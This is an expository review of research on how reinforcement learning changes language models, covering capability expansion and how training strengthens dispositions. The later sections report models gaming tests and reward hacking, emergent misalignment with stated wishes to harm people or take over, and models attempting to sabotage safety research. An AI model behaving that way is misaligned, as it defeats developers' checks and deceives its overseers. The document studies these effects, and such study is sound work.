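### RL on pre-training checkpoints

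The effect of RL also seems to depend on earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They trained some copies directly with GRPO, some on worked solutions, and some on worked solutions and then with GRPO.

Bansal and colleagues found that GRPO after supervised training raised pass@1 on GSM8K and slightly lowered pass@32, the familiar pattern of sharpening. They suggest that supervised training had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so RL refined those solutions. When they applied GRPO directly to a pre-training checkpoint, both measures rose. After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, GRPO raised pass@1 from about 2% to 18% in the runs that succeeded, though some runs at this early stage failed to improve.

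This is evidence that sharpening is not built into the RL objective, and the expansion is clear at k = 32. But no larger k was tested, and Yue and colleagues' base models often overtook the trained ones only with tens or hundreds of samples. A base model that solves 2% of problems with one attempt may also need many more attempts to catch up than one that solves 35%.

Supervised training can't be the only cause of sharpening either, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models also went straight from the base model to RL. Their starting models were much stronger. Qwen2.5-7B already solved 96.2% of MATH500 within 256 attempts, so RL could have added at most 3.8 points there, although the benchmark could still show problems that the model could no longer solve after RL.

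But starting from a weak model does not guarantee an expansion. On the harder MATH problems, direct RL was less effective than supervised training for the same billion-parameter model. Enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters raised its scores but not the gain from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pre-training increased the gain substantially, and direct RL then matched supervised training. RL needed some successes to build on, and in this experiment changing the pre-training data helped provide them more than increasing model size did.

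## Evidence that RL builds new procedures

If the base model can already solve most of a benchmark's problems given many attempts, the benchmark provides little evidence about whether RL has created anything new. Several researchers have therefore invented tasks that could not have appeared in pre-training data, so that they know which skills the model starts with. In many of these experiments, RL produces solutions that the starting model fails to find in hundreds or thousands of attempts. It does so by combining and compressing skills the model already has. Where researchers also tried filtered fine-tuning, it made much less progress than RL.

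### Shortcuts in an invented grammar

Abdulsalam and colleagues built a language of 20 letters in which each letter can expand into any one of up to three longer strings. Suppose the rules include b → dff, c → ae and a → bc. The word dffae then contracts to a in three steps. Replacing dff with b gives bae, replacing ae with c gives bc, and replacing bc with a leaves a. No two letters share a string, so each contraction has only one possible result.

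A small model was pre-trained from scratch on random chains of expansions and contractions that had no goal and applied one rule at a time. The pre-training data therefore had no examples of *merged steps*, which perform two successive contractions in one (e.g. bae → a), or *parallel steps*, which perform two separate contractions at once (e.g. dffae → bc).

In the RL task, the model gets a long word and must contract it to the single letter it grew from. It may write only 256 tokens, and for each step it writes out the whole word before and after the change. At difficulty 1, the shortest solution with one rule per step fits within the limit. At difficulties 2 through 5, that solution is one to four steps too long. A sample earns a reward of 1 if each step continues from the last and the final letter is right, even if the steps break the rules.

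The table gives the base model's results, in percent, on 16 new problems per level.

| Attempts | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 | Difficulty 4 | Difficulty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50.0 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 50.0 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 |

The base model solved none of the 32 hardest problems, which span two difficulty levels, in 1,024 attempts each. After GRPO training on only difficulties 1 to 3, the model could solve problems at these two harder levels within 16 attempts.

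Because the rules are known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could classify every step the model wrote. Early in training, ordinary contractions became more reliable. Valid merged steps started to spread after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered ordinary contractions by about iteration 12,500. Parallel steps became common after that. By the end, most of the merged steps were ones the model had used at an earlier checkpoint, so it had built up a set of reusable shortcuts.

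Filtered fine-tuning used the same prompts, reward and number of fresh samples per prompt as GRPO. It improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it fell furthest behind on the hardest problems. The filtered model also tried many shortcuts, but most broke the rules, as one would expect from a method that never compares successes with failures.

This comparison is better controlled than Chaudhry's, in which the filter also lacked fresh samples. One other difference is that the filter kept training on prompts that all four samples had solved, which GRPO doesn't use. This extra training on easy prompts may explain part of the gap.

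The length limit was not the base model's only obstacle, since it failed on 6 of the 16 problems whose solutions did fit. With more tokens, it might still have solved many of the hard problems one rule at a time, and RL would then have taught it only to write shorter solutions. But even the shorter procedures are new, because pre-training contained none of them.

The sampling settings are a smaller concern, as in Yue and colleagues' tests. During training, Abdulsalam and colleagues sampled only from the five most likely tokens at each step, and the same setting in the base model's test could have excluded some solutions.

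The shortcuts also depended on how the pre-training data arranged contractions. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, an unweighted generator picks the contraction one time in four. The standard data gave contractions four times the weight of expansions, so the generator picked the contraction four times in seven. This weighting makes contractions more frequent and produces longer runs of them. With little weighting, RL never reliably produced merged or parallel steps.

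To separate the two effects, Abdulsalam and colleagues pre-trained another model on about as many contractions as a moderately weighted run, but with fewer in succession. Under RL, this model behaved much like the unweighted one. So the model had to have seen sequences of contractions, which RL could then compress, and not just many contractions.

### The same test on a pre-trained model

A model trained only on letter strings might memorize a list of shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on Boolean circuits, chains of logical operations that the model must simplify. They replaced the names of the operations with arbitrary tokens so the model could not use what it had learned about logic in earlier training. Supervised training then taught it what each token meant and how to eliminate one operation at a time. GRPO rewarded only the final result, with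 a limit of 128 tokens.

The supervised model solved 39 of the 40 circuits whose step-by-step solutions fit within the limit. On the four harder levels, it rarely found a solution even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of these levels within 16 attempts. Each of these solutions used at least one merged step, and an exact check found no invalid steps in them.

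The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model could not have memorized particular strings. The next table shows how often the model correctly used four merged steps in the test circuits where they applied. Supervised training had demonstrated none of the four. In the table, X and Y stand for any part of a circuit.

| Merged step | Required during RL | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
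| X xor (Y xor Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y xor not Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y xor Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The model generalized to a step that RL had never required, but only to one closely related to the steps it had learned. In the top three rows, the expression in brackets always has the same value and drops out. The last row works differently, and the model never used it. This test did not include a model trained by filtering, so it cannot show whether filtering would have produced the same steps.

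### Composing functions the model already knows

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it has learned separately. They wrote 25 functions that change a string, for example by removing its vowels or sorting its letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately by showing it the definitions, keeping its correct predictions and fine-tuning it on them with the definitions removed. Later prompts contained only the functions' names.

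They then trained copies of this model either on single functions or on nested pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)). The test problems used functions that this second stage had left out. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25 | Near 0 |
| Filtered fine-tuning on pairs, several rounds | 15 | 2.6 at most |
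| RL on pairs | 64 | 27 |

RL on pairs also raised accuracy on four nested functions from about 1% to 15%. On problems with three functions, more than half of the answers from the starting model, the filtered model and the model trained on single functions ignored the nesting altogether. RL on pairs eliminated this error, and most of the remaining mistakes were in applying a single function.

On problems with five functions, the gains grew with the number of attempts. A model trained with RL on single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. Yue and colleagues found the reverse pattern on mathematics benchmarks. On single functions and pairs, which the starting model could often solve when given many attempts, the lead shrank as the number of attempts grew.

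The skill carried over to Countdown, the number game. A model that had learned basic Countdown arithmetic as well as the string functions solved about 17% of three-number problems. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RL that included pairs of functions raised it to 35%, although neither run contained a Countdown problem. A model with the same string training but no Countdown arithmetic failed completely.

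Abdulsalam and colleagues object that a large pre-trained model may already contain patterns of composition, which RL only amplifies. Llama's training data certainly included nested function calls in ordinary program code, and Yuan and colleagues' starting model could already solve many pairs given enough attempts. RL may have made the model do regularly what it previously did occasionally. Even so, that change let it solve problems with five functions that the starting model mostly failed in 1,024 attempts.

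The comparison with filtering is less clean than in the grammar experiment, because RL refreshed its samples after every 16 problems, while filtering produced a whole training set in each round. The task may also be unusually hard to learn by filtering. One of the functions removes repeated neighbouring letters, so it doesn't change a string that has none. The model can overlook this function on such a string and still answer correctly, and filtering would then train it to overlook the function.

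### Practising single steps

Yuan and colleagues found that RL on single functions hardly helped their model solve longer problems. But in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained large gains on longer problems by training only on single operations. They invented four kinds of arithmetic, including one that encodes ordinary numbers as letters and one that combines moves of a Rubik's Cube. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 100 steps of GRPO on problems with one operation, then tested them on problems with two to five.

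After RL, a model had a pass rate of at least 12.5% on 22.6% of the test problems it had failed in all 128 attempts before RL. The average pass rate in this group was about 60%. Wang and colleagues explain the jump by gains on separate steps that multiply, as in the earlier 50-step example. If the reliability of each of five steps rises from 30% to 70%, the chance of getting all five right rises from 0.24% to 16.8%. They found correlations of 0.69 to 0.96 between the product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps and its accuracy on whole problems.

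However, failing 128 times is weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem. A model with a pass rate of 0.24% would solve the problem within 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time, so more attempts could have shown that many of these problems were solvable. Some of the gain may also have come from learning how to present an answer, because the average reward started near zero even on single operations and then rose sharply. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models less accurate on some operations they had previously mastered, while the Qwen models mostly avoided such losses.

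The models in the two experiments had different weaknesses. After RL on single functions, Yuan and colleagues' model got about 90% of single functions right. If it had always applied both functions and made independent errors, it would have solved about 81% of the pairs, but it solved fewer than 25%, so it could carry out the steps but usually failed to combine them. Wang and colleagues' problems look like ordinary expressions, which a pre-trained model probably already knows how to work through in order, so making each step more reliable was enough.

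Other results suggest that combining skills is often harder than learning them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models with RL on separate mathematical skills. The models became good at each skill but almost always failed when a solution needed two together. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training gave the models no reason to combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this reply. It finds that practicing skills separately may not be enough for tasks that combine them, and that practicing the combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

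### How a combination comes within reach

Suppose a problem takes six steps, and the model carries out each step correctly with probability r. It attempts all six in the right order with probability j. If these events are independent, the pass rate is j × r⁶. The table shows how many correct samples a developer could expect from 1,000 such problems, with 16 samples each, as a model goes through two phases of training.

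| | r | j | Pass rate | Correct samples in 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.0036% | 0.6 |
| After practice on short problems | 0.9 | 0.05 | 2.7% | 425 |
| After training on six-step problems | 0.9 | 0.8 | 43% | 6,800 |

At the start, the 16,000 samples will probably contain no complete solution, so neither GRPO nor a filter has anything to reinforce. Even with 1,024 attempts at a given problem, the base model would have less than a 4% chance of solving it. But it solves shorter problems fairly often, and training on those raises r from 0.3 to 0.9. This multiplies the pass rate on six-step problems by 3⁶, or 729, before training has rewarded any six-step solution.

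About 35% of the groups of 16 samples now include a success. Every success attempts all six steps and almost none of the failures do, so training starts to raise j, which multiplies the pass rate by another 16. Altogether, the pass rate has risen almost 12,000-fold.

Wang and colleagues' training mainly raised r, and Yuan and colleagues' RL on pairs mainly raised j. The merged steps in the grammar helped by reducing the number of steps instead. If the model learns to do two steps as one with the same reliability of 0.9, six steps become three, and the chance of getting them all right rises from 53% to 73%.

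None of this requires penalties for wrong answers. A filter that gets fresh samples also reinforces correct steps and complete solutions, which is how *STaR*'s model learned longer and longer sums. Song and colleagues' puzzle experiment also updates only on correct samples. Worked solutions first demonstrate the basic operations, and the RL data then introduces new combinations of them. Filtering probably stalled in the grammar because it kept copying invalid steps along with the good ones, which would stop r from rising in the example.

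Real combinations also differ in structure, not only in number of steps. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked the shapes of the expressions a model wrote in Countdown during RL. The model learned to handle more numbers and different expression shapes than it had seen in training. It mastered shallow, balanced shapes such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deep, lopsided ones such as a + (b × (c − d)). Among expressions of the same depth, it remained unreliable on those with most of the operations on the right.

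### What must already be present

If RL builds procedures from parts, its success should depend on which parts pre-training supplied. To test this, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all of the training data in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then ran GRPO on problems of various lengths and measured pass@128, counting a solution only if both the steps and the answer were right, to rule out lucky guesses.

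On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, regardless of the training data. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 both at those lengths and at 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost never succeeded. These gains reached 42 points, but there were none when the training problems were already familiar or far too hard.

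Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why earlier studies disagree. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pre-training covers heavily, while the studies that report new abilities mostly use tasks with little coverage in pre-training. The explanation fits the experiments above, though it comes from very small models and a single family of problems.

A second experiment varied the pre-training data instead. The models learned long problems in one setting, such as a zoo, and saw only the simplest two-operation problems in another, such as a school. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pre-training data or less, RL did not transfer the longer reasoning to it. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. Even 1% is a lot of text, about 100 million tokens if the share is measured in tokens.

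Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed amount of computation between RL and *mid-training*, an intermediate stage in which the model learns to predict the text of worked solutions to problems near the limit of its ability. Combining the two did 10.8% better than RL alone on the hardest problems. Giving most of the computation to mid-training worked best for one-attempt accuracy on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while giving most of it to RL worked best on problems with more operations.

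A model can learn individual operations and still fail to combine them. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. All three models learned each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 test problems that mixed the two, even with 64 attempts per problem. Qu then trained the models with GRPO, either directly or after supervised training on 100 or 300 examples of mixed sequences. The table shows pass@1 before and after RL, in percent.

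| Mixed examples before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| 300 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

Without mixed examples, RL did not improve the two Qwen models. Gemma had seemed just as unable to solve the test problems, yet it improved to 47.6%. Qu found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 samples, so its success rate could have been as low as one in about 20,000 samples. These rare successes were enough for RL to start improving the model, and a test on 150 other problems had missed them.

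RL can also work when a model cannot reliably perform every operation on its own. Qu trained models that had learned only the first operation and then saw the second in 300 mixed examples. These models could hardly ever perform the second operation alone, but they sometimes used it correctly within a sequence, and RL raised their pass@1 from below 1% to between 17% and 40%. In Qu's results, the best predictor of whether RL will work is whether the model ever samples a complete solution during training. Qu acknowledges that there is not yet evidence that testing the separate skills improves this prediction.

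The same condition helps explain why *Select and Improve* (2026) disagrees with Yuan and colleagues. *Select and Improve* trained models on chains of small algebra problems. When the supervised data included chains of two, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five. When the data included no chains, RL didn't help, although the models could already solve each part. Yuan and colleagues needed no such examples, probably because their Llama model had much broader training and already combined two functions occasionally.

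*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found a similar contrast on strings with four nested functions. Direct RL stayed below 3% accuracy. After a supervised warm-up on compositions, accuracy was about 40% on one set of functions and 48% on another. RL then raised these figures to about 50% and 61%, using half as many tokens as direct RL. Most of the gain in this case came from the warm-up rather than from RL.

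### Evidence from ordinary reasoning tasks

Experiments on invented tasks show where a skill came from, but not how often RL builds new procedures in the models that developers use. *Composition-RL* (2026) comes closer to answering that question by chaining ordinary mathematics problems, so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. After RL on chains of two, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three rose to 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after RL on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. These are averages over single attempts, so they show that the skill extends to longer chains, but they don't rule out that the base model could already solve such chains given enough attempts.

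The best-known claim that RL gave a general reasoning model new abilities comes from *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. As in *DeepSeek-R1*, they periodically updated the reference model used for the KL penalty. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded every time, while the starting model never succeeded however many samples they drew.

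Wu and colleagues found that a successor model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, lost more solvable problems than it gained, which is the main reason for caution. Long training may therefore build new procedures on some tasks while the model loses solutions on others, and an average over all tasks would hide the gains. The starting model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, so it may already have had many of the parts needed for the new procedures.

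Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out to raise the limit on what a model can solve. In each of three rounds, they drew 256 samples per problem to find problems that the model rarely or never solved. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 of these problems, and the student trained on those solutions, then trained with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which the base models had failed all 256 attempts, but failed in 38 cases where the base models had succeeded.

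Much of the improvement may come from the teacher, whose solutions could have introduced the new methods that RL then made reliable. Separating the teacher's effect from RL's would require a model trained on the teacher's solutions without RL. The starting scores are also oddly low. Qwen2.5-7B got 17.7% on MATH500 with one attempt, but Karan and Du measured 49.8% for the same model. If a length limit or the answer format lowered the base models' scores, some of the improvement may come from fixing that. The gain for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH500 is harder to dismiss, since pass@256 rose from 73.6% to 88.0% with the curriculum and fell to 55.4% with ordinary RLVR.

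In 2026, AI systems also solved famous open problems in mathematics. The proofs are new, so these systems can produce results that no training text contained. RL's contribution is unclear, because the systems combine it with pre-training, long searches and, in many cases, teams of agents and programs that check proofs. A new proof can also consist of familiar steps in a new order, and a large enough search might find it even if RL had only reweighted what the model could already produce. To measure RL's contribution, a developer would have to run the same search with the pre-RL model and with one trained by filtering.

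## How selecting samples strengthens dispositions

A verifier usually scores only the final answer or the finished program, but the update raises the probability of the whole sample, including any reasons the model gave for its actions. Training can therefore strengthen a motive that no one chose to reward, such as pleasing the grader.

### One reward for the whole sample

Suppose a model writes programs and a verifier runs tests on them. In 90% of the samples, the model reasons about how to do what the user wants, and 40% of these pass. In the other 10%, it reasons about how to pass the tests. This leads it to check each test before it finishes, so 60% of these pass. Assume every program that passes is correct, so the verifier never rewards cheating.

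Out of 100 samples, 36 user-focused and 6 test-focused ones pass, so the test-focused motive appears in 14% of the 42 accepted samples. If the model learns to match the accepted samples exactly, and each motive keeps its pass rate, every round of sampling and filtering multiplies the odds of the test-focused motive by 60/40, or 1.5.

| Rounds of filtering | Samples with the test-focused motive | Overall pass rate |
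|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 42% |
| 1 | 14% | 43% |
| 5 | 46% | 49% |
| 10 | 87% | 57% |

GRPO also strengthens the test-focused motive, because that motive appears in 14% of the successes and only 7% of the failures. If the motives had equal pass rates, neither method would favour one on average. If the user-focused samples passed more often, both methods would strengthen the user-focused motive instead.

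The change matters on tasks where the two motives lead to different actions. Suppose a later task contains a faulty test, and the model cheats to pass it in 30% of test-focused samples and 2% of user-focused ones. Ten rounds of training on correct programs would then have raised its rate of cheating on such tasks from about 5% to 26%, entirely by reweighting two motives it already had.

### Cheating learned from honest answers

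In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) made a model cheat more by training it only on honest answers. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each had one wrong test case. A correct program fails that test, so the model can pass every test only by writing a special case for it.

Azarbal and colleagues generated the training samples with a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if that required special cases. With this prompt, the model cheated in 28% of its answers. They drew ten samples per problem, kept honest ones, and removed by hand two or three cheats that an automated judge had missed, which left 146 samples.

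After training on honest samples with the system prompt in place, the model cheated less on new problems of the same kind. When the system prompt was removed before training, the model cheated significantly more than it had originally.

The reasoning in the samples suggests why. Half of the honest samples mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. Training on these samples without the system prompt taught the model to think about the tests without being told to. A model that matched the samples exactly would never cheat, because every sample ended honestly. The model must therefore have picked up the habit of thinking about tests more readily than the habit of answering honestly afterwards.

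Results from other models support this explanation. Training on the same samples made GPT-4o cheat more, but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheat less. Those two models probably had less to learn about thinking of the tests and more to learn from the honest endings. In every model, training without the system prompt led to more cheating than training with it.

Azarbal and colleagues did not train a model on the programs alone, which would have shown whether the reasoning was essential. They found the effect in one kind of coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think it is almost certainly not why current leading models cheat. Ordinary RL uses the same prompt for sampling and training, and when they did the same, the honest samples reduced cheating. Accepted samples would strengthen a bad motive in ordinary RL only if the motive were more common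 among successes than among failures, as in the example above.

Turner sees the result as support for his older view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. A commenter on the post objected that this combines two claims, one about written reasoning and one about hidden computation. Training clearly makes the written reasoning more likely. But the gradient changes the weights in whatever way most easily produces the same text, which need not strengthen the hidden computation that originally produced it. The experiment supports the claim about written reasoning but doesn't settle the one about hidden computation.

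Swapping the prompts the other way can reduce misbehaviour. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* samples from the model under one prompt, then updates it under another that encourages misbehaviour more, without changing the reward. This reduced how much the models learned to deceive, to write code for particular test cases and to pursue a known evaluation metric at the expense of sound work.

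### Traits carried by lists of numbers

In Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, a reader could at least see the test-focused reasoning. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that filtered data can pass on a trait even when no trace of it is visible, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it with models whose weights are public:

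1. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves a certain animal, such as cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators.
4. A student model, which never sees the teacher's system prompt, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

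The student sometimes names the teacher's animal far more often than before. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

The effect is fragile, however. The 50.4% share came from a LoRA adapter of rank 32, where the rank limits how complex a change the adapter can make. At rank 4 the share was 9.1%, and the effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all of the model's weights. The 50.4% also required the student to have the same default system prompt in training and testing. Without a prompt in testing, the share was 12.9%. They also found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

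These experiments show that a filter cannot be relied on to remove a trait it does not test for. They are weaker evidence about a model that trains on its own samples, because the teacher's system prompt made it differ from the student, and its numbers contained information about that difference. If a model's samples come from its current policy under the same prompt, a filter that accepts them at random produces an average update of zero. With such samples, selection can strengthen a hidden trait only if the trait is correlated with the reward, apart from chance effects in small batches.

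### From one bad habit to many

A trait can also spread far beyond the tasks where it was rewarded. In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained to misbehave in one narrow area starts to misbehave in many others. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered this by training models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world.

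OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for the cause of the misalignment inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. As Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model*, several features became more active in the misaligned models. The most influential one also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Strengthening it made the model misbehave more, and weakening it had the opposite effect. The bad behaviour therefore seems to draw on something the model learned before anyone trained it to misbehave.

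The OpenAI study also found emergent misalignment after RL that rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers, so the effect does not require supervised training on text the model didn't write. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred benign samples restored its good behaviour.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study. Anthropic first trained models on text about reward hacks, then deliberately rewarded bad answers by running RL on tasks that the models could hack. The models reliably learned to hack the tasks, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including by attempting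 to sabotage safety research.

When the prompt presented hacking as acceptable, the models still learned to hack but did not become broadly misaligned. This technique, called *inoculation prompting*, also works in supervised training on insecure code, where the prompt explicitly asks for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare it to a child who learns to act by playing a bully in a school play, whereas a child praised for real bullying learns to bully.

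The supervised version is cleaner evidence because the model trains on essentially the same answers with and without the changed prompt. In RL, the prompt also affects which samples the model writes. Both show that knowing which actions a developer rewarded is not enough to predict the resulting disposition.

### Rewarding good traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They wrote descriptions of 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. A language model then generated difficult conversations in 12 areas, such as health, law and engineering, with criteria for judging the response to each. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical study that the assistant cited earlier is real, and the assistant should withdraw the claim.

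These conversations made up 5% of the data in an otherwise standard RL run. A baseline model trained on standard data alone, with the same amount of computation. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other researchers or teams had built for other purposes. Across all 53, it scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher than the baseline. It had statistically significant gains on 30 evaluations and significant declines on 3.

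Three further runs changed the conversations or the reward:

| Conversations in the 5% | What the reward measured | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Health only | Good traits | Better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health |
| All areas except health and science | Good traits | Better across 10 health and mental-health evaluations |
| All areas | General helpfulness | No significant improvement on any of 10 evaluations |

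The last run is the most informative about selection because it used the same conversations as the main run, which improved significantly on 7 of those 10 evaluations. The gains therefore depended on which responses the reward favoured, not just on seeing the conversations. The effect can also spread well beyond the training topic. In the health-only run, the score for avoiding reward hacks rose from 13.6% to 40.0% on programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly.

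Part of the improvement may come from caution. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. But when neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. The model might also have learned to recognize tests. It did better than the baseline on 14 of 16 evaluations drawn from real use, but by an average of only 3.6 points.

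The trained traits were also harder to undo. A prompt that told the model to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. On a general misalignment test, the trait-trained model lost 0.08 points and a comparison model lost 0.36. But that comparison model had no RL training, so a long RL run of any kind might have given the same protection.

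### Filtering and RL on the same disposition

Azarbal and colleagues used filtered fine-tuning, while Jagadeesh and colleagues used RL. Neither team compared the two methods on the same model with the same reward, so their results do not show which method changes a disposition more. OpenAI's persona study found emergent misalignment after both supervised training and RL, but its supervised training did not use the model's own filtered samples.

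EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used both supervised fine-tuning and RL to teach models to cheat on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. RL produced less cheating than expected, and Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In the supervised experiments, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models extended cheating to new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. EleutherAI therefore suspects that the choice of model caused the weak RL results, so the experiments are better evidence of differences between the two model families than between the two training methods.

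In a matched comparison with fresh samples, the two methods should favour the same motives on average. But filtering would probably copy more motives that happened to accompany a success, just as it copied more invalid steps in Abdulsalam and colleagues' grammar.

### Selecting a character

The *persona selection model* is an attempt to explain why narrow training has such broad effects. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, of Anthropic, set it out in February 2026 and credit the idea to earlier writers. To predict text well, a language model has to learn how people and fictional characters of many kinds think and act. Post-training then refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. Each training example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt.

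This resembles Bayesian updating, with characters as the hypotheses. Suppose the Assistant has an 89.9% chance of being careful, a 10% chance of being careless and a 0.1% chance of being malicious, and that these characters would put a security hole in a program 1%, 30% and 90% of the time, respectively. After one insecure program, the careless character is the most likely, at 75%, and the malicious one has risen only to 2%. After ten in a row, the malicious character is at 99.8%, because it writes insecure programs most consistently.

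The example helps answer the objection that the theory could explain either result. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who know little about security, so if emergent misalignment had never appeared, supporters could have said that the theory predicted this too. The calculation shows that a rare character can prevail despite the base rates if the training data are consistent enough. But it uses assumed figures, and if careless programmers were the more consistent source of such code, the same method would predict a careless Assistant. Predictions made before an experiment would support the theory more than explanations made afterwards.

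Other evidence does support the idea that training selects a character. After being trained to use outdated bird names, a model answered as if it were living in the 19th century and gave the number of US states as 38. We would expect this if training had selected a character from that period, but it is hard to explain if the model had only learned about birds. Researchers have also found that features learned in pre-training usually keep their meaning after post-training. In one comparison, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model.

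Marks and colleagues allow for new learning. For example, no character in the pre-training text knows how to use Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so Claude has to learn it in post-training. In their view, the model learns that the Assistant has this skill. The theory is therefore compatible with the evidence that RL builds new procedures. It is mainly about what directs those procedures, and a model could learn an entirely new way to solve equations while the character using it stayed the same.

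### Whether heavy RL leaves the characters behind

Critics of the theory doubt that it will hold under much more RL. They argue that RL keeps whatever earns reward, even if no person would think that way. The most successful samples may be the least like human writing, especially once a model solves problems that no person can. Rewarding those samples would weaken the parts of the network that imitate people and strengthen new ones. Critics also point to signs that written reasoning becomes harder to read under strong RL, which would be surprising if training only chose among human-like characters.

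RL can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters to draw on. Networks that started from random weights and played only against themselves became superhuman at chess and Go. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this, but they argue that a language model can already pursue goals flexibly by simulating someone who has them, and that training tends to reuse existing abilities. They expect this argument to weaken as developers scale up post-training, although they did not notice the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

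They also describe an intermediate possibility. Suppose a developer rewards a model for keeping users engaged. The model might learn a simple mechanism that switches to another character whenever a user seems bored. No character would want to keep the user engaged, but the whole system would act as if it did, and someone who studied only the characters would miss this.

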